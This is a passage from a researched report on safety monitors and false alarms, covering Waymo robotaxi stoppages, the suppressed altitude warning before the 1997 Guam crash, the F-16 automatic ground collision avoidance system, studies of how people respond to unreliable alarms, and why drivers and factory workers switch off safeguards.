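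Growth explains more of the pattern. Waymo started driving on California's freeways only in November 2025 and widened its California service area in August 2026. By late 2026 it had more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities. More miles on new kinds of road bring more rare situations, even if the software stays the same or improves. Expansion is a commercial decision, and so is how soon a company returns to freeways after a fix. The DMV's criticism was that the fix had not worked. Regulators have raised the same concern about the school-bus fix. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed that fix.

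### What the safety figures cover

Waymo told the March hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. That is the company's own figure, but outside data are also favorable. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road.

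Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes in California in 2026 up to 19 November. This total can mislead because Waymo has by far the largest robotaxi service, so it would lead the list even if its cars were the safest on it. The count also does not show who was at fault.

A reduction of anything like 88% in serious crashes would outweigh a lot of blocked traffic. Critics who want robotaxis off the road because they stall have to explain why the extra injuries from human drivers would be acceptable. But the figure cannot settle either dispute. It counts only crashes, so it leaves out an ambulance that waits 40 minutes behind a stalled car. It also provides little evidence about freeways, because Waymo had been driving on them in California for only about four months when it quoted the figure. The failures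 to stop happened in unusual situations involving floods, cones or police signals, which make up a tiny share of all miles, so a car could handle each of them worse than a person and still be much safer on average.

### What California makes operators report

Robotaxi operators in California report stoppage events to the Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, and immobilizations to the DMV, which licenses the vehicles.

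At a commission hearing in January 2026, a Waymo representative said stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A judge reprimanded the company for refusing to disclose its total number of stoppages and claiming it was a trade secret, The Voice reports. By March, the supervisors were citing a figure of 1,593 stoppages.

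A 2024 California law, AB 1777, also required robotaxi companies, from July 2026, to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The law provides for emergency geofences, which tell the cars to stay out of a crisis area. San Francisco has little say because the state holds nearly all the powers, and local officials in San Diego renewed their call for more local control after the incident on the tracks, according to Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*.

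The published outage figures count only stops of at least two minutes, which hides part of the problem. In the queue model with 800 cars, the average wait was 2.3 minutes. If the operator answered requests a little faster and cut the average to 1.9 minutes, many stops would no longer be counted, although nearly as many cars would be standing in the road at any moment. A figure for total standing time would be much harder to improve without clearing the streets.

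## Ground-collision warnings at Guam and in the F-16

Aviation has dealt with needless safety warnings for much longer than robotaxi companies have. Some of the oldest concern *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilots do not notice the danger or cannot respond in time. These warnings often sound needlessly because aircraft must fly near the ground to land, and fighter pilots also fly low in training. At Guam, a US island territory in the Pacific, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped the needless warnings by switching off all ground-collision warnings almost everywhere around the airport, and in August 1997 an airliner crashed in the area where they were off. Engineers working on the F-16 fighter instead had a computer wait until almost the last moment when the aircraft could still avoid the ground, and then fly the escape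 itself.

### Switching off the warning at Guam

The *minimum safe altitude warning* is software in air traffic controllers' radar system. It compares each aircraft's transmitted and predicted altitudes with a safe minimum for that place. For an aircraft approaching a runway, the minimum can follow a sloping line just below the normal descent path. When an aircraft is too low, or soon will be, the controller sees and hears an alert and has to warn the pilots by radio.

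NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) reports that the FAA installed the system at Guam in 1990 to cover a circle of 55 nautical miles (102 km) around the radar. Controllers believed that many of its alerts were false. In 1993, FAA technicians prepared new software that suppressed every alert within 54 nautical miles of the radar, and the facility began using it in February 1995. The warning then worked only in a ring one nautical mile wide, about 3.6% of the original area.

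NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes the change as a temporary measure until someone found a better fix for the nuisance alarms. The Guam facility, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre had reportedly agreed to it, but nobody documented the agreement. FAA evaluators noticed the suppression in July 1995 and recorded it as an "informational" item, which required no follow-up. An update in April 1996 kept the same setting, and a second evaluation a year later did not mention it. The measure had no end date, so it stayed in place until the crash, two and a half years after it began.

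The NTSB had warned the FAA about suppressing ground-collision alerts. In September 1989, a USAir jet descended too early towards Kansas City and struck transmission cables in an area where the FAA had suppressed the alerts to reduce false ones. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible. The FAA issued guidance, and in January 1994 the NTSB closed its recommendation as satisfied. That same month, the FAA's technical centre delivered the software that suppressed nearly all the alerts at Guam.

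### What the warning could have shown

Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul with 254 people on board, approached Guam in rain early on 6 August 1997. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, staying above 2,000 feet until they passed one marker and above 1,440 feet until they passed a radio beacon. The captain had the first officer select each lower altitude too soon, and the autopilot flew down through both limits. The aircraft hit high ground about 3 miles from the airport, and 228 people died.

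After the crash, FAA technicians and NTSB investigators ran the original warning software on the flight's data. It produced an alert as the aircraft passed 1,700 feet, 64 seconds before impact. The alert would have appeared at the radar centre, but by then the crew were talking to the airport tower, which had no working radar display. The radar controller would have had to call the tower controller, who would have had to call the crew, and the NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time for this.

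That is plausible but not certain. The radar controller was still responsible for monitoring the flight but had stopped following it, and when the alert would have sounded he was on a call to another control centre that lasted about eight more seconds. An audible alarm is useful when a controller is not looking at the screen. A cruder warning on his other radar screen was still active that night, but it made no sound and appeared only 6 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to pass it on.

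The crew would also have had to act on the tower's warning. FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reproduces the findings that the first officer properly called for the crew to abandon the landing after an automatic altitude callout in the cockpit, and that the captain did not react properly. A warning from the tower would have come much earlier and from outside the cockpit, so he might have taken it more seriously.

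### The weight of the inhibition among the causes

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the captain failed to brief and fly the approach adequately and that the first officer and flight engineer failed to monitor him effectively. The board said that the captain's fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training contributed to those failures. It listed the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning and its failure to manage the system adequately as contributing factors in the accident, but its analysis concluded that corrective action by the FAA could have prevented the crash.

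*Boeing 747-300*, the FAA's later summary of the accident, says that the inhibition was "due to reliability concerns". It leaves out the word "intentional" and the failure to manage the system. When the NTSB asked during the investigation for documents explaining the change, the FAA could not give specific reasons.

The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, once technicians had adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts. The facility still had about 18 nuisance alarms a day. Nobody has published the rate from before the warning was suppressed, so we can't tell how much the adjustment helped, but controllers could evidently work with the remaining alarms.

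By a rough calculation, suppressing the warnings could have saved only about $330,000 a year, assuming eighteen nuisance alarms a day that each took $50 worth of a controller's attention. At $13 million per death, a crash like Flight 801 costs about $3 billion. Suppose an alert would prevent only one such crash in ten, perhaps because controllers had grown used to ignoring it. Keeping the warning on would still be worthwhile if an airliner headed for the ground near Guam more than about once in 900 years. A system with many times more nuisance alarms would be harder to defend, though even then the FAA could have suppressed them in a few problem areas instead of almost everywhere.

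Inspections after the crash found problems with the warning at other facilities. At Aspen, Colorado, it was out of service because of false alerts in the mountains, although pilots had been told. At Florence, South Carolina, inspectors found an area where warnings were suppressed without anyone's knowledge. At two other facilities, staff had set the minimum altitudes hundreds of feet too low. Such faults can last until somebody tests the system, because nobody complains about a warning that stays silent.

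### Why the F-16 needed more than a warning

Controlled flight into terrain destroyed a quarter of the fighter aircraft that the US Air Force lost over forty years, according to Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*. The F-16 had several warning systems, but each warning had to come early enough for the pilot to notice it, decide what to do and pull up. Pilots flying at low level were often that close to the ground on purpose, so the warnings sounded needlessly and pilots learned to ignore them. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, add that some turned the systems off. Burns, who led the team that later developed the replacement, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite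 the added systems.

A warning also can't help a pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, therefore takes control of the aircraft, rolls it until the wings are level, pulls up hard and hands control back. It can act later than a warning would have to sound, because it doesn't have to allow for a pilot's reaction time.

### Three ranked requirements

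The designers gave the system three requirements in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm. The system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not impede. It must not keep the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

If a lower-priority requirement conflicts with a higher one, the higher one prevails and the system becomes inactive. For example, the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version for other aircraft, explains that the system should inhibit itself if it cannot verify the sensor data on the aircraft's orientation. Otherwise, it could pull "up" while upside down and fly the aircraft into the ground.

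Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off. If needless activations lead them to do so, ranking the pilot's mission above the pilot's life can make sense even for a designer who cares only about lives. Suppose a version that activates readily would prevent every collision while switched on, and a more restrained version would prevent 98%. If pilots left the restrained version on but switched the other off for more than 2% of the flying in which collisions threaten, the restrained version would save more of them.

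### Pilots choose the last acceptable moment

To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, the developers had them fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached their own comfort threshold. The pilots then rated their anxiety so that the researchers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call the result a *nuisance budget*, the interval between the moment when pilots would no longer consider a recovery a nuisance and the moment when the hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground.

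An activation inside that interval seldom interrupts a pilot who was about to pull up, because an attentive pilot would already have done so, and it still comes early enough to work. Under the cost rule for stops, waiting does no harm until recovery becomes impossible, and each moment without a response makes it more likely that the pilot will never respond. Uber's one-second hold also gave false alarms time to clear, but it began only when the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits.

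Pilots wanted a timely, aggressive recovery that used much of the aircraft's manoeuvring capability. A gentle recovery has to start earlier, when more pilots would still consider it needless. Lyons and colleagues found that a single equation could approximate the acceptable timing for all aircraft, because the aggressive manoeuvre already reflects each aircraft's limits.

Fifteen test pilots said in interviews that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had seen it work in extensive testing, so a squadron pilot new to it might be harder to convince.

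### Calculating the time that is left

The system finds the aircraft's position by satellite navigation and locates it on a digital terrain map. It scans an area ahead, usually a fan that bends with the aircraft's turn and becomes an octagon in a steep dive. The software divides this area into strips across the flight path and takes the highest point in each to build a side profile of the ground ahead. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, including the initial delay, the roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up. If that path touches the profile, the system starts the recovery.

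A simplified version shows how much height this takes. An aircraft at speed v in a dive of angle γ, pulling 5 g, has roughly 4 g available to bend its path upwards, since the rest offsets its weight. Over flat ground, it loses about

v² × (1 − cos γ) / (4g)

before it is level. The table adds one second for the delay and the roll, and assumes a speed of 250 metres per second (486 knots).

| Dive angle | Height lost each second before the pull-up | Height needed for an automatic recovery | Height needed if a pilot first takes 2 seconds to react |
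|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 22 m | 30 m | 70 m |
| 30° | 125 m | 340 m | 590 m |
| 60° | 217 m | 1,010 m | 1,450 m |

No single altitude can serve as the threshold, because at 500 metres the aircraft in the shallow dive has plenty of room while the one in the steepest dive can no longer recover. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, therefore measures safety by the *available reaction time*, which is how long the aircraft can delay its recovery and still clear the ground. In the simplified version, that is the spare height divided by the height lost each second. Under the test plan for smooth terrain, crews started with at least 4 seconds and could work down to 1.5, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable.

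Errors in the map, the navigation or the autopilot use up part of the nuisance budget, because the system has to start sooner to allow for them. A 50-metre height error makes it start 0.4 seconds sooner in the 30° dive but 2.3 seconds sooner in the 5° dive. Needless activations are therefore hardest to avoid in low, shallow flight over hills, which probably makes up much of the low-level training that the designers had promised not to disturb.

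### What the designers gave up

The designers gave up most of the safety margin by having the system wait, so the recovery has to work the first time. They also took away much of the pilot's control during the recovery. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Skoog as saying that in tests where pilots could override the recovery, a push in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds lost hundreds of feet of altitude. The system therefore locks pilots out of roll and yaw while it is flying. They can still pull up harder, and they can cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

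The system also does not prevent every collision. Lyons and colleagues give its design goal as preventing up to 98% of historical cases. Griffin and colleagues claim that the tested version would have prevented every past F-16 accident of this kind in which the landing gear was up. The claim excludes aircraft with their wheels down for landing, when flying towards the ground is normal and an automatic pull-up would often be a nuisance. Flight 801 crashed on a landing approach, which this claim does not cover.

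The head-up display shows two arrowheads that move toward each other as the aircraft nears the trigger point, so that pilots can avoid an unwanted recovery. Test pilots liked being able to anticipate when the system would trigger. Lyons and colleagues caution that a pilot could also use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground than before, which would cancel some of the added safety.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

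The Air Force and NASA tested versions of Auto GCAS for more than two decades before it entered service. They demonstrated it on an ordinary F-16 in 1998, but the aircraft needed new hardware that was then too expensive. In 2001, a test pilot and a photographer died when their F-16 flew into the ground, and Air Force Reserve Command quotes a squadron commander who believed the system could have saved them. The final test programme, which ended in 2010, included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. This puts the failure rate below about 1 in 560, with 95% confidence, under similar conditions.

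The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that Auto GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, but gives no date for the count. In 2016, the system recovered an unconscious pilot's F-16, starting at about 8,700 feet and 650 knots, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). By the formula above, a 60° dive at that speed takes about 5,600 feet to recover from, even over ground at sea level, so a last-moment trigger can still come at a high altitude.

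The FAA VAIL Project states that the F-16 has had no accidents of this kind since the Air Force installed the system more than eight years earlier. It doesn't list the crashes it considered, and the statement almost certainly doesn't cover older F-16s that never received the system. Even if it is right, 11 saves and no misses would only show, with 95% confidence, that the system prevents more than about 76% of such accidents. The 98% figure is based more on simulated replays and flight tests than on the service record.

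### What a learned robot policy lacks

Auto GCAS only checks whether a recovery would still work, without predicting whether the pilot will make a mistake. The check is reliable because the hazard is mapped and does not move, engineers can calculate closely how an F-16 flies, and the recovery takes seconds and hardly ever fails. Even other aircraft cannot always use this design. According to the FAA VAIL Project, slower aircraft, which climb less well, need at least three recoveries to choose from: straight ahead, left and right.

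A robot run by a learned policy usually has no equivalent of the terrain map. In a kitchen or a street, the hazards include people, loose objects and spilled liquid, and a monitor has to recognise them before it can calculate anything. Engineers can usually model the robot's own motion well, but they can't model contact well enough to predict whether a grasp will slip, and they can't reliably predict what a pedestrian will do next.

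Robots differ most from the F-16 in the recovery. In the RESCUE experiments, the scripted recovery could help in only about half of one policy's failed runs, and the alarms often came too late for it to work. If engineers don't know the last moment at which a robot can recover, they can't safely wait for it, so the monitor has to act on early signs of trouble, when many runs would still succeed without help. An F-16 recovery also returns control to a pilot who has usually regained awareness and is climbing away from the ground, whereas a robot's recovery returns control to the same policy, perhaps in front of the same object that confused it.

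Some robot hazards meet all three conditions. A factory arm moving towards a fixed wall has a known obstacle, predictable motion and brakes that stop it within a calculable distance, so its monitor can let the policy continue until just before the arm has to brake. If the arm is carrying an open beaker, it has to stop more gently, so the engineer must make the monitor trigger earlier.

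## Experiments on how people respond to frequent false alarms

F-16 pilots learned to ignore their ground-collision warnings, and some turned them off. A robot's monitor usually can't wait until the last moment as Auto GCAS does, so people working beside the robot will get many needless alarms. Psychologists have studied the effects of such alarms for decades, and their results conflict. In one laboratory experiment, people whose warning aid often raised false alarms did worse than people with no aid. But air traffic controllers responded to true alerts no less reliably when nearly half of all their alerts were false. Drivers also switch off some warnings that are accurate.

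### Compliance, reliance and crying wolf

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines *compliance* as the tendency to take the action that an alert calls for, and *reliance* as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. A technician complies with a robot arm's alarm by walking over each time it sounds, and relies on it by getting on with other work while it is silent.

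In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance, because people have less reason to believe an alarm that is often wrong. Missed detections should reduce reliance, because people can no longer assume that all is well when the alarm is silent. When false alarms make people respond slowly to true ones, or not at all, psychologists call it the *cry-wolf effect*, after the fable of the shepherd boy. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a well-known book on it in 1984.

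The cost rule for stops also applies to people responding to alarms. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless response, responding to every alarm is best as long as more than 1 in 11 is true. But Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their subjects matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true. The other 10% responded to all alarms or to none.

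Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and a person responds to a random quarter of all alarms, that person misses three out of four emergencies on average. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless response, matching is almost three times as bad as responding every time. In the illustrative robotaxi fleet, where about one stop in 380 was justified, a dispatcher who responded to one stop in 380 at random would miss nearly every real event.

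### An aid that was worse than no aid

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms do more harm than misses. They paid 32 students to do two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place on the upper part of a screen. They also watched a gauge on the lower part and pressed a key when its value left a safe range. The range changed every 30 seconds, and the gauge was deliberately hard to read, so checking it took some mental arithmetic.

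Each student did 80 trials after some practice, and the gauge left its range in half of them. One group had no aid. The others had an automated aid that announced failures in a synthesized voice. One aid was always right. The other two were right on 60% of trials, but one tended to give false alarms and the other to miss failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

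| Group | True alarms | Failures with no alarm | Detection score | Time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | no alarms | 40 | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Aid that was always right | 40 of 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Aid prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The detection score measures how well people told failures from normal readings, with zero meaning chance. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms scored lower than students with no aid and took more than twice as long to report a failure. Students whose aid was prone to misses did not do significantly worse than students with no aid on either measure.

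The students still reported 93% of the failures that the false-alarm-prone aid announced, but they took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for students whose aid was always right. Dixon and colleagues infer that the slower group checked the gauge before agreeing with the aid. The checks were imperfect, since this group also agreed with about a third of the false alarms. So the cry-wolf effect here was mostly a delay, which matters more when a robot is about to hit someone than when it has dropped a block.

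The false alarms also appeared to reduce reliance. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. Yet even before any alarm sounded, they followed the target worse than students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the aid altogether. They also consider another explanation, that the students may have been reading the gauge ahead of time to judge the next alarm faster. That would have been sensible, because an alarm came in nine out of ten trials. If this explains the result, a monitor that sounds a few times a day would reduce reliance much less.

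Each group had only eight students, and the researchers dropped one for unusually poor tracking. The tracking scores of the two groups with faulty aids did not differ significantly. However, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an experiment with student pilots, favours a cockpit traffic alert that gives more false alarms over one that misses more conflicts.

### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

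In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 16 studies to find out how reliable an aid must be to help. Reliability here is the share of all cases, with or without an alarm, in which the aid is right. They scored each of 35 comparisons by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Designers have since often quoted 70% as a minimum.

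The FAA wanted to know whether it could use this figure to judge if a tool for predicting aircraft conflicts was good enough to show to more controllers. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis on 12 studies with 34 comparisons. It measured the size of each effect, which does not depend on the number of participants, instead of counting significant results. The crossover point was 65%, close to the earlier figure, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%.

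The crossing point also rests on very little evidence of harm. Only 2 of the 12 studies, one of them the gauge experiment, included a comparison in which the aid made people worse, and both came from one research group that used similar tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossing point. Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* offers some independent support. In their experiment, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's detection, and one that was right 60% of the time did not. This fits a crossing point between 60% and 85%, although an aid that fails to help is not necessarily harmful.

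A single reliability figure is also a poor way to judge a robot's monitor. When dangerous conditions are rare, a monitor that never sounds is right almost all the time. The robotaxi monitor in the opening example is right on more than 99.99% of its checks, but more than 99% of its stops are needless. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the FAA's tool. Its reliability was above the whole interval for the crossing point when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that had correctly produced no alert, but below the whole interval when they left those pairs out.

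The share of alarms that were true did not predict the benefit either. In one of the studies, a visual search task, only 23% of the alarms were true, but people did much better with them than without. In the gauge experiment, 56% were true and people did worse with them.

Workload may explain the difference. In 19 of the 34 comparisons, people had no other task, and the aid helped in all 19, sometimes when it was only 67% reliable. In all nine comparisons where the aid did harm, people were doing several things at once. Those nine come from the same research group, so something else about its experiments could be responsible. But a technician who looks after a dozen robot arms also has several things to do at once, so the favourable results from single-task experiments may not apply.

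### Controllers who had already acted

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect in real work. Conflict alerts warn controllers that two aircraft are about to come too close. They took radar tracks from around 497 alerts at five US facilities and recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came too close.

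Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry-wolf effect "appeared to be absent". Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

That last finding explains much of the result. A controller who is already watching both aircraft hardly needs the alert, so a loss of trust in it would barely show in the radar data. The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect. It contained about 260 true alerts, or about 50 per facility if they were evenly spread, and a response rate based on 50 alerts could easily be off by 10 percentage points by chance.

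A study in which 47% of alerts were false also can't show how people respond when almost every alert is false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports that 313 of the 315 conflict alerts that a West African control centre recorded over 11 months were false. It warns that controllers may come to disregard such alerts, especially if they sound the same as other alarms. The two true alerts were far too few to show whether controllers had become slower to respond. Robot monitors that look for rare events will be closer to this case than to the American case.

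### Cheap checks and unneeded alarms

Whether false alarms do harm depends partly on the cost of checking them. Let q be the share of alarms that are true, C_false the cost of responding to a false alarm, C_miss the cost of ignoring a true one, and k the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. The average cost per alarm is (1 − q) × C_false for responding without checking and q × C_miss for ignoring it. Checking is the best choice when k is smaller than both.

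The earlier costs were $10 for a needless response and $10,000 for a missed hazard. If 0.26% of alarms are true, responding to every alarm without checking costs an average of $9.97 per alarm. Ignoring every alarm costs $26, so it is never the best policy at these figures. A $1 check is well worth making, but if a check costs more than $9.97, it is cheaper to respond to every alarm unchecked.

People may still ignore alarms because they don't bear all the consequences. A dispatcher spends her own time and attention on a check, but a missed hazard mostly hurts somebody else. Workload raises k, the burden of checking, because a person who checks has to neglect another task. The students had to do arithmetic while steering a target, whereas a controller can check an alert by looking at the screen she is already watching. In earlier experiments by the same group, pilots of a simulated drone only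 had to see whether a gauge was in its green or red zone, and the evidence of harm to reliance was weaker. Dixon and colleagues attribute this to insensitive measurements, but those pilots also met only two or three errors of one kind, compared with the students' 32.

It also matters whether an alarm was false or merely unneeded. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of minimum safe altitude warnings at en-route centres were nuisances. They based the estimate on how long alerts lasted, how often controllers responded and when. Because this method relies partly on controllers' behaviour, it can class a correct alert as a nuisance if nobody needed it, which may be one reason why their figure for conflict alerts is higher than 47%. An alert about a conflict that the controller is already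 solving interrupts her, but it gives her no reason to doubt the next one because it shows that the system works.

People ignore alarms they don't believe, but they may switch off even an alarm they believe if it interrupts them too often.

### Lane warnings that drivers switch off

Lane departure warnings, for example, sound when a car crosses a lane marking without a turn signal. Many drivers change lanes without signalling, so they get correct warnings about something they already know.

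The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, has repeatedly sent observers to dealerships to see which systems are on in cars brought in for service. In an early count of Hondas, only a third had the lane warning on, but all except one had forward collision warning on, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*. A forward collision warning sounds much less often in normal driving. In a 2016 count of nine makes, 51% of cars had their lane system on.

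*Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) found that the figure was 87% by 2023, based on 2,384 cars around Washington, DC. It ranged from 56% to 99% by manufacturer. Mazda and Volvo, whose owners mostly leave the systems on, made up about two-thirds of the sample, so the overall rise is exaggerated. But use also rose for Ford, Honda and Volvo when each is compared with its own earlier figure.

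Nearly all lane departure systems now steer the car gently back into its lane instead of only warning the driver. Many vibrate the steering wheel instead of beeping, and IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports much lower use for the two makes that still relied on sounds and visual alerts. Systems that drivers control through a settings menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button. This difference may reflect inconvenience more than acceptance, because some annoyed drivers probably never find the menu.

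Speed warnings show how much the form of the alert matters. Visual warnings were on in 70% of the cars that had them, but only 14% of the cars that could also sound an alert had the sound on. In some of the other 86%, the sound was off from the factory rather than turned off by the driver. A 2017 Mazda manual lists the sound as off by default, and only 2% of Mazdas had it on. In an earlier IIHS survey, more than 60% of drivers said they would keep such a sound on, so what people say about alarms can differ a lot from what they do.

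The newest figures come mostly from surveys with different questions. *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (European Transport Safety Council, 2026) summarises answers from more than 500 truck drivers, 59% of whom did not use their assistance systems continuously. Nearly one in five often switched them off. trans.info gives the results for each system. For *Is technology ruining new cars*, the consumer group Which? asked drivers in Britain what they turned off at least some of the time.

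| Source | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues, cars seen in 2023 | lane departure | off in 13% |
| Cox and colleagues, cars seen in 2023 | front crash prevention, where drivers can disable it | off in 4% |
| Which?, UK drivers | lane-keep assist | 42% turn it off at least sometimes |
| Which?, UK drivers | speed assist | 46% turn it off at least sometimes |
| trans.info, German truck drivers, 2026 | lane-keeping assist | about 56% do not use it regularly |
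| trans.info, German truck drivers, 2026 | speed assist | 16% do not use it regularly |
| trans.info, German truck drivers, 2026 | emergency braking | 5% do not use it continuously |

The 13% and 42% figures can both be right, because a driver who turns lane-keeping off on one narrow road a month counts in the British figure, but an observer at a dealership would probably find the system on. Which? reports that half of the British drivers who turned it off said it was dangerous, annoying or distracting. *Driver assist technology saves lives* (Haghani, Vij and colleagues, 2025) reports that one in five drivers in Australia whose cars have assistance features has switched at least one off.

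In both the American counts and the German survey, people left emergency braking on far more often than lane-keeping. Drivers may tolerate emergency braking because it rarely interrupts them, but they may also place more value on protection from a serious crash. The German Road Safety Council, which ran the survey, attributes much of the switching off to poor training, since about 32% of the drivers had received no instruction.

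Drivers can also find alerts about their own behaviour too frequent. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* reports a survey of nearly 3,500 Subaru owners whose cars monitor them for inattention. While 87% kept the feature on most or all of the time, the few who had turned it off complained that the alerts were annoying and too frequent. A manufacturer can reduce such complaints by making a system act later, but the system then gives less protection. An engineer at Thatcham Research, quoted in CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows*, says a car that intervenes sooner is more insurable but also more annoying to drive.

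### Forty minutes at a screen and months beside a robot

Experiments on people who supervise robots with oversensitive monitors are scarce. Among the studies above, those with simulated drones are the closest match. In the comparisons that Rein and colleagues collected, people did worse on average with a drone aid that was right 64% of the time than with no aid, and slightly worse with one that was right 80% of the time, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. The FIPER and FoMo-FD papers measure how often their monitors' alarms were right, but not how technicians respond to repeated false alarms.

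Laboratory experiments are good at isolating causes. Dixon and colleagues gave two groups aids that were equally reliable and differed only in the direction of their errors, so the false alarms very probably caused the difference in response time. Counting cars in a dealership can't establish cause in this way. The delay appeared within 40 minutes, in students who had a cash incentive to do well.

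But the experiment differs from work beside a robot in several ways. The gauge failed in half the trials, whereas a good robot may run for weeks without a real emergency. After every trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right. A technician who ignores an alarm may never learn whether it was true, and so can't notice when an update improves the monitor. The students also couldn't switch off their aid, but Guam's technicians switched off the altitude warning, and some factory workers disable machine guards.

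After months of practice, technicians may respond faster to true alarms, or they may stop checking alarms. They could get faster by learning, for example, that an alarm is usually false when the sun is low and usually true when the gripper is empty. The employer could test which happens by running identical robots at two alarm thresholds and comparing how quickly people respond to true alarms at each.

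Real failures alone are too rare to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the response rate from 95% to 85%, the employer would need about 140 true alarms at each threshold. With one real failure a month at each threshold, that would take more than 11 years. The employer could get results sooner by staging faults without warning, but if most true alarms are drills, staff may come to treat the real ones as drills too.

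## Why workers defeat safeguards on factory machines

Some factory workers disable the safeguards on their machines. German accident insurers have twice asked safety specialists how often this happens. In a 2006 report, the specialists estimated on average that people had defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. In a survey from 2020 to 2022, the estimate was that people had defeated safeguards on 27% of machines across all industries. Most of the recorded reasons concern safeguards that work correctly but get in the way of a job. Neither survey included a question about false alarms.

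Defeating a safeguard means deliberately making it ineffective, for one task or permanently. The surveys cover three main kinds of safeguard. A fixed guard is a fence or cover that stays in place during work. A movable guard is a door or hood, usually with an interlock switch that stops the machine when the guard is open. The third kind, which the insurers call protective devices in the narrower sense, includes light barriers, pressure-sensitive mats and controls that keep both of the operator's hands busy.

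### The estimate of 37%

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) used two questionnaires in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*. In 2004, the insurers' inspectors and people on the insurers' training courses returned 940 copies of the short one. About 65% of the respondents were inspectors or company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that people had permanently defeated 14.1% of the protective devices on machines and temporarily defeated another 22.7%, for a total of 36.8%.

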